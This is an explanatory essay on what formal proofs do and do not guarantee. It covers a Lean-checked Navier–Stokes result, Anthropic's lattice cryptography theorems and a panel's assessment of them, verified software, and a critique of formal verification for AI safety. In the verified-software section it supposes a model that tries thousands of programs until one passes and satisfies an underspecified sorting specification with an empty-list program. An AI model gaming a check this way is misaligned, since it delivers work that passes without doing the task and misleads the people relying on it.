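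Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, raise the same issue about OpenAI's result, arguing that the Lean proof does not match the written one and so gives no assurance that the written argument is correct. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than Turing's problem of deciding whether any given program halts.

The mismatch does not cast doubt on the theorem, because any valid proof is enough if the Lean statement is right. But it matters to someone who wants to learn from the 166 pages or reuse a step from them, because the Lean check does not cover those steps. The result about ambiguity concerns all possible texts, so mathematicians can still compare a particular paper with its translation.

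Even a correct statement may answer a narrower question than people assume. OpenAI proved that a fluid starting at rest can reach unlimited speed when a smooth outside force acts on it. This is one of the official versions of the prize problem, but it leaves open what happens without a force. The proof is also about the equations, not real water. Water cannot move infinitely fast, so the equations no longer describe it where they predict that it would.

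### From a theorem to its practical meaning

Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography show that much can remain undecided after a computer has checked a proof. Lattice cryptography protects data with hard math problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use it because experts expect it to withstand future quantum computers. Major browsers, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM.

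In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers with proofs in Lean. The main result is a method that could let a quantum computer solve certain lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. Someone who read only this might conclude that the standards are broken.

They are not, because the theorem describes how the work grows as the problems become very large. The number of steps is roughly

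n^(c × log₂ n)

where n measures the size of each component of the lattice and c does not depend on n. For ML-KEM and ML-DSA, n is 256, so the formula gives 2^(64c) steps. If c were 1, that would be 2^64, which large ordinary computers can manage. If c were 20, it would be 2^1280, which no computer ever could. A theorem about growth holds in both cases.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, therefore had to estimate how much computation the attack would actually take. It concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far from feasible. The theorem also applies to growing n, whereas the standards keep n at 256 and add components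 to increase security.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make it practical. It advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can support, and design systems in which one method can be replaced with another. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, tells organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed change is the greater risk.

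A proof checker could not have produced this advice, because it depends on the cost of quantum computers, how often people make mistakes, and what researchers may discover next. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) adds that the Lean theorems do not exactly match every claim in the papers, and links to Anthropic's list of the differences. The proofs still made the panel's job easier by letting its members concentrate on what the results meant.

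### Verified software

The same method works for programs. A programmer writes a *specification*, an exact description of what the program must do, and then proves that the program meets it for every possible input, not just the inputs covered by unit tests.

The specification can be wrong, however. Suppose someone asks a model for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A model that tries thousands of programs until one passes may well find the empty-list program first, because it is the easiest to write and to prove correct.

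Someone therefore has to check the specification, but only once for any number of candidate programs, as with an answer key. This saves substantial work when the specification is much shorter than the program, as it is for sorting, but less when describing the task exactly takes as long as writing the code.

Con-leche, a verified proof checker for Lean, shows that verified software can be practical. Its short specification requires everything it accepts to be consistent with set theory. De Moura reports that it checks Lean's entire mathematics library in about 100 seconds and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. But a proof checker is unusually well suited to verification because its whole purpose is mathematical.

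*Formal Verification is Overrated* is a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the software researcher who created Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on random inputs. It argues that people expect too much from formal proofs. Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software as one safety measure among several, but objects to larger claims, especially that proofs could make AI systems safe.

Language models are hard to verify formally partly because even a small one has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round these numbers, so a proof that treats them as exact may not apply to the real system.

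A second reason is that a proof about the real world needs a mathematical description of it. The proof shows only that the system is safe if the description is accurate, and somebody still has to establish that it is. Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal to require proof that each sequence made by a DNA synthesis machine is harmless to people. Nobody can write the description such a proof needs, because biologists do not know what much of human DNA does.

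Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified programs could replace AI models. Ordinary software does worse at the tasks machine learning is best at, so people would keep using the models for those tasks and still face the risks.

Many useful guarantees are much narrower, which partly answers the objection. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* suggests proving that a company's security rules do not contradict one another, or that an automated contract can never cost its owner more than a fixed sum. Neither proof needs a theory of biology or an analysis of a language model. Proofs are also becoming easier to produce, which helps. One reader of the post points out that people still have to work out whether they specified the right thing, but easier proofs let them try a specification, see what it allows, and revise it.

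This reply does not refute Hatfield-Dodds's main point. A proof about a contract's maximum cost does not show that signing it is a good idea, just as a proof about lattices did not show which encryption to use.

### Fields without formal proofs

In many fields, people can't yet state their questions in a form that a proof checker accepts. Koren compared three ways for Claude Opus 4.8 to work without a proof checker. All three addressed the same problem in economic theory, about how to discourage students and teachers from manipulating grades.

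In the simplest version, the model wrote one careful proof after being told to leave no gaps and to mark anything unproven. In the second, a model from OpenAI tried to refute each result while a program tested the formulas on random numbers. In the third, a team of agents divided the work, and a reviewing agent had to approve each part.

The attempts at refutation exposed three false claims, including one about whether the scheme would pay for itself. The reviewing agent rejected one whole part of the third project. Only the model that wrote the single proof had checked it, though the proof looked the most finished of the three.

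Koren tested only one problem and describes the mathematics as unverified, so the comparison shows only that these things can happen. A second model is a much weaker check than a kernel, but any counterexample it finds is useful because a person can usually confirm it with a short calculation.
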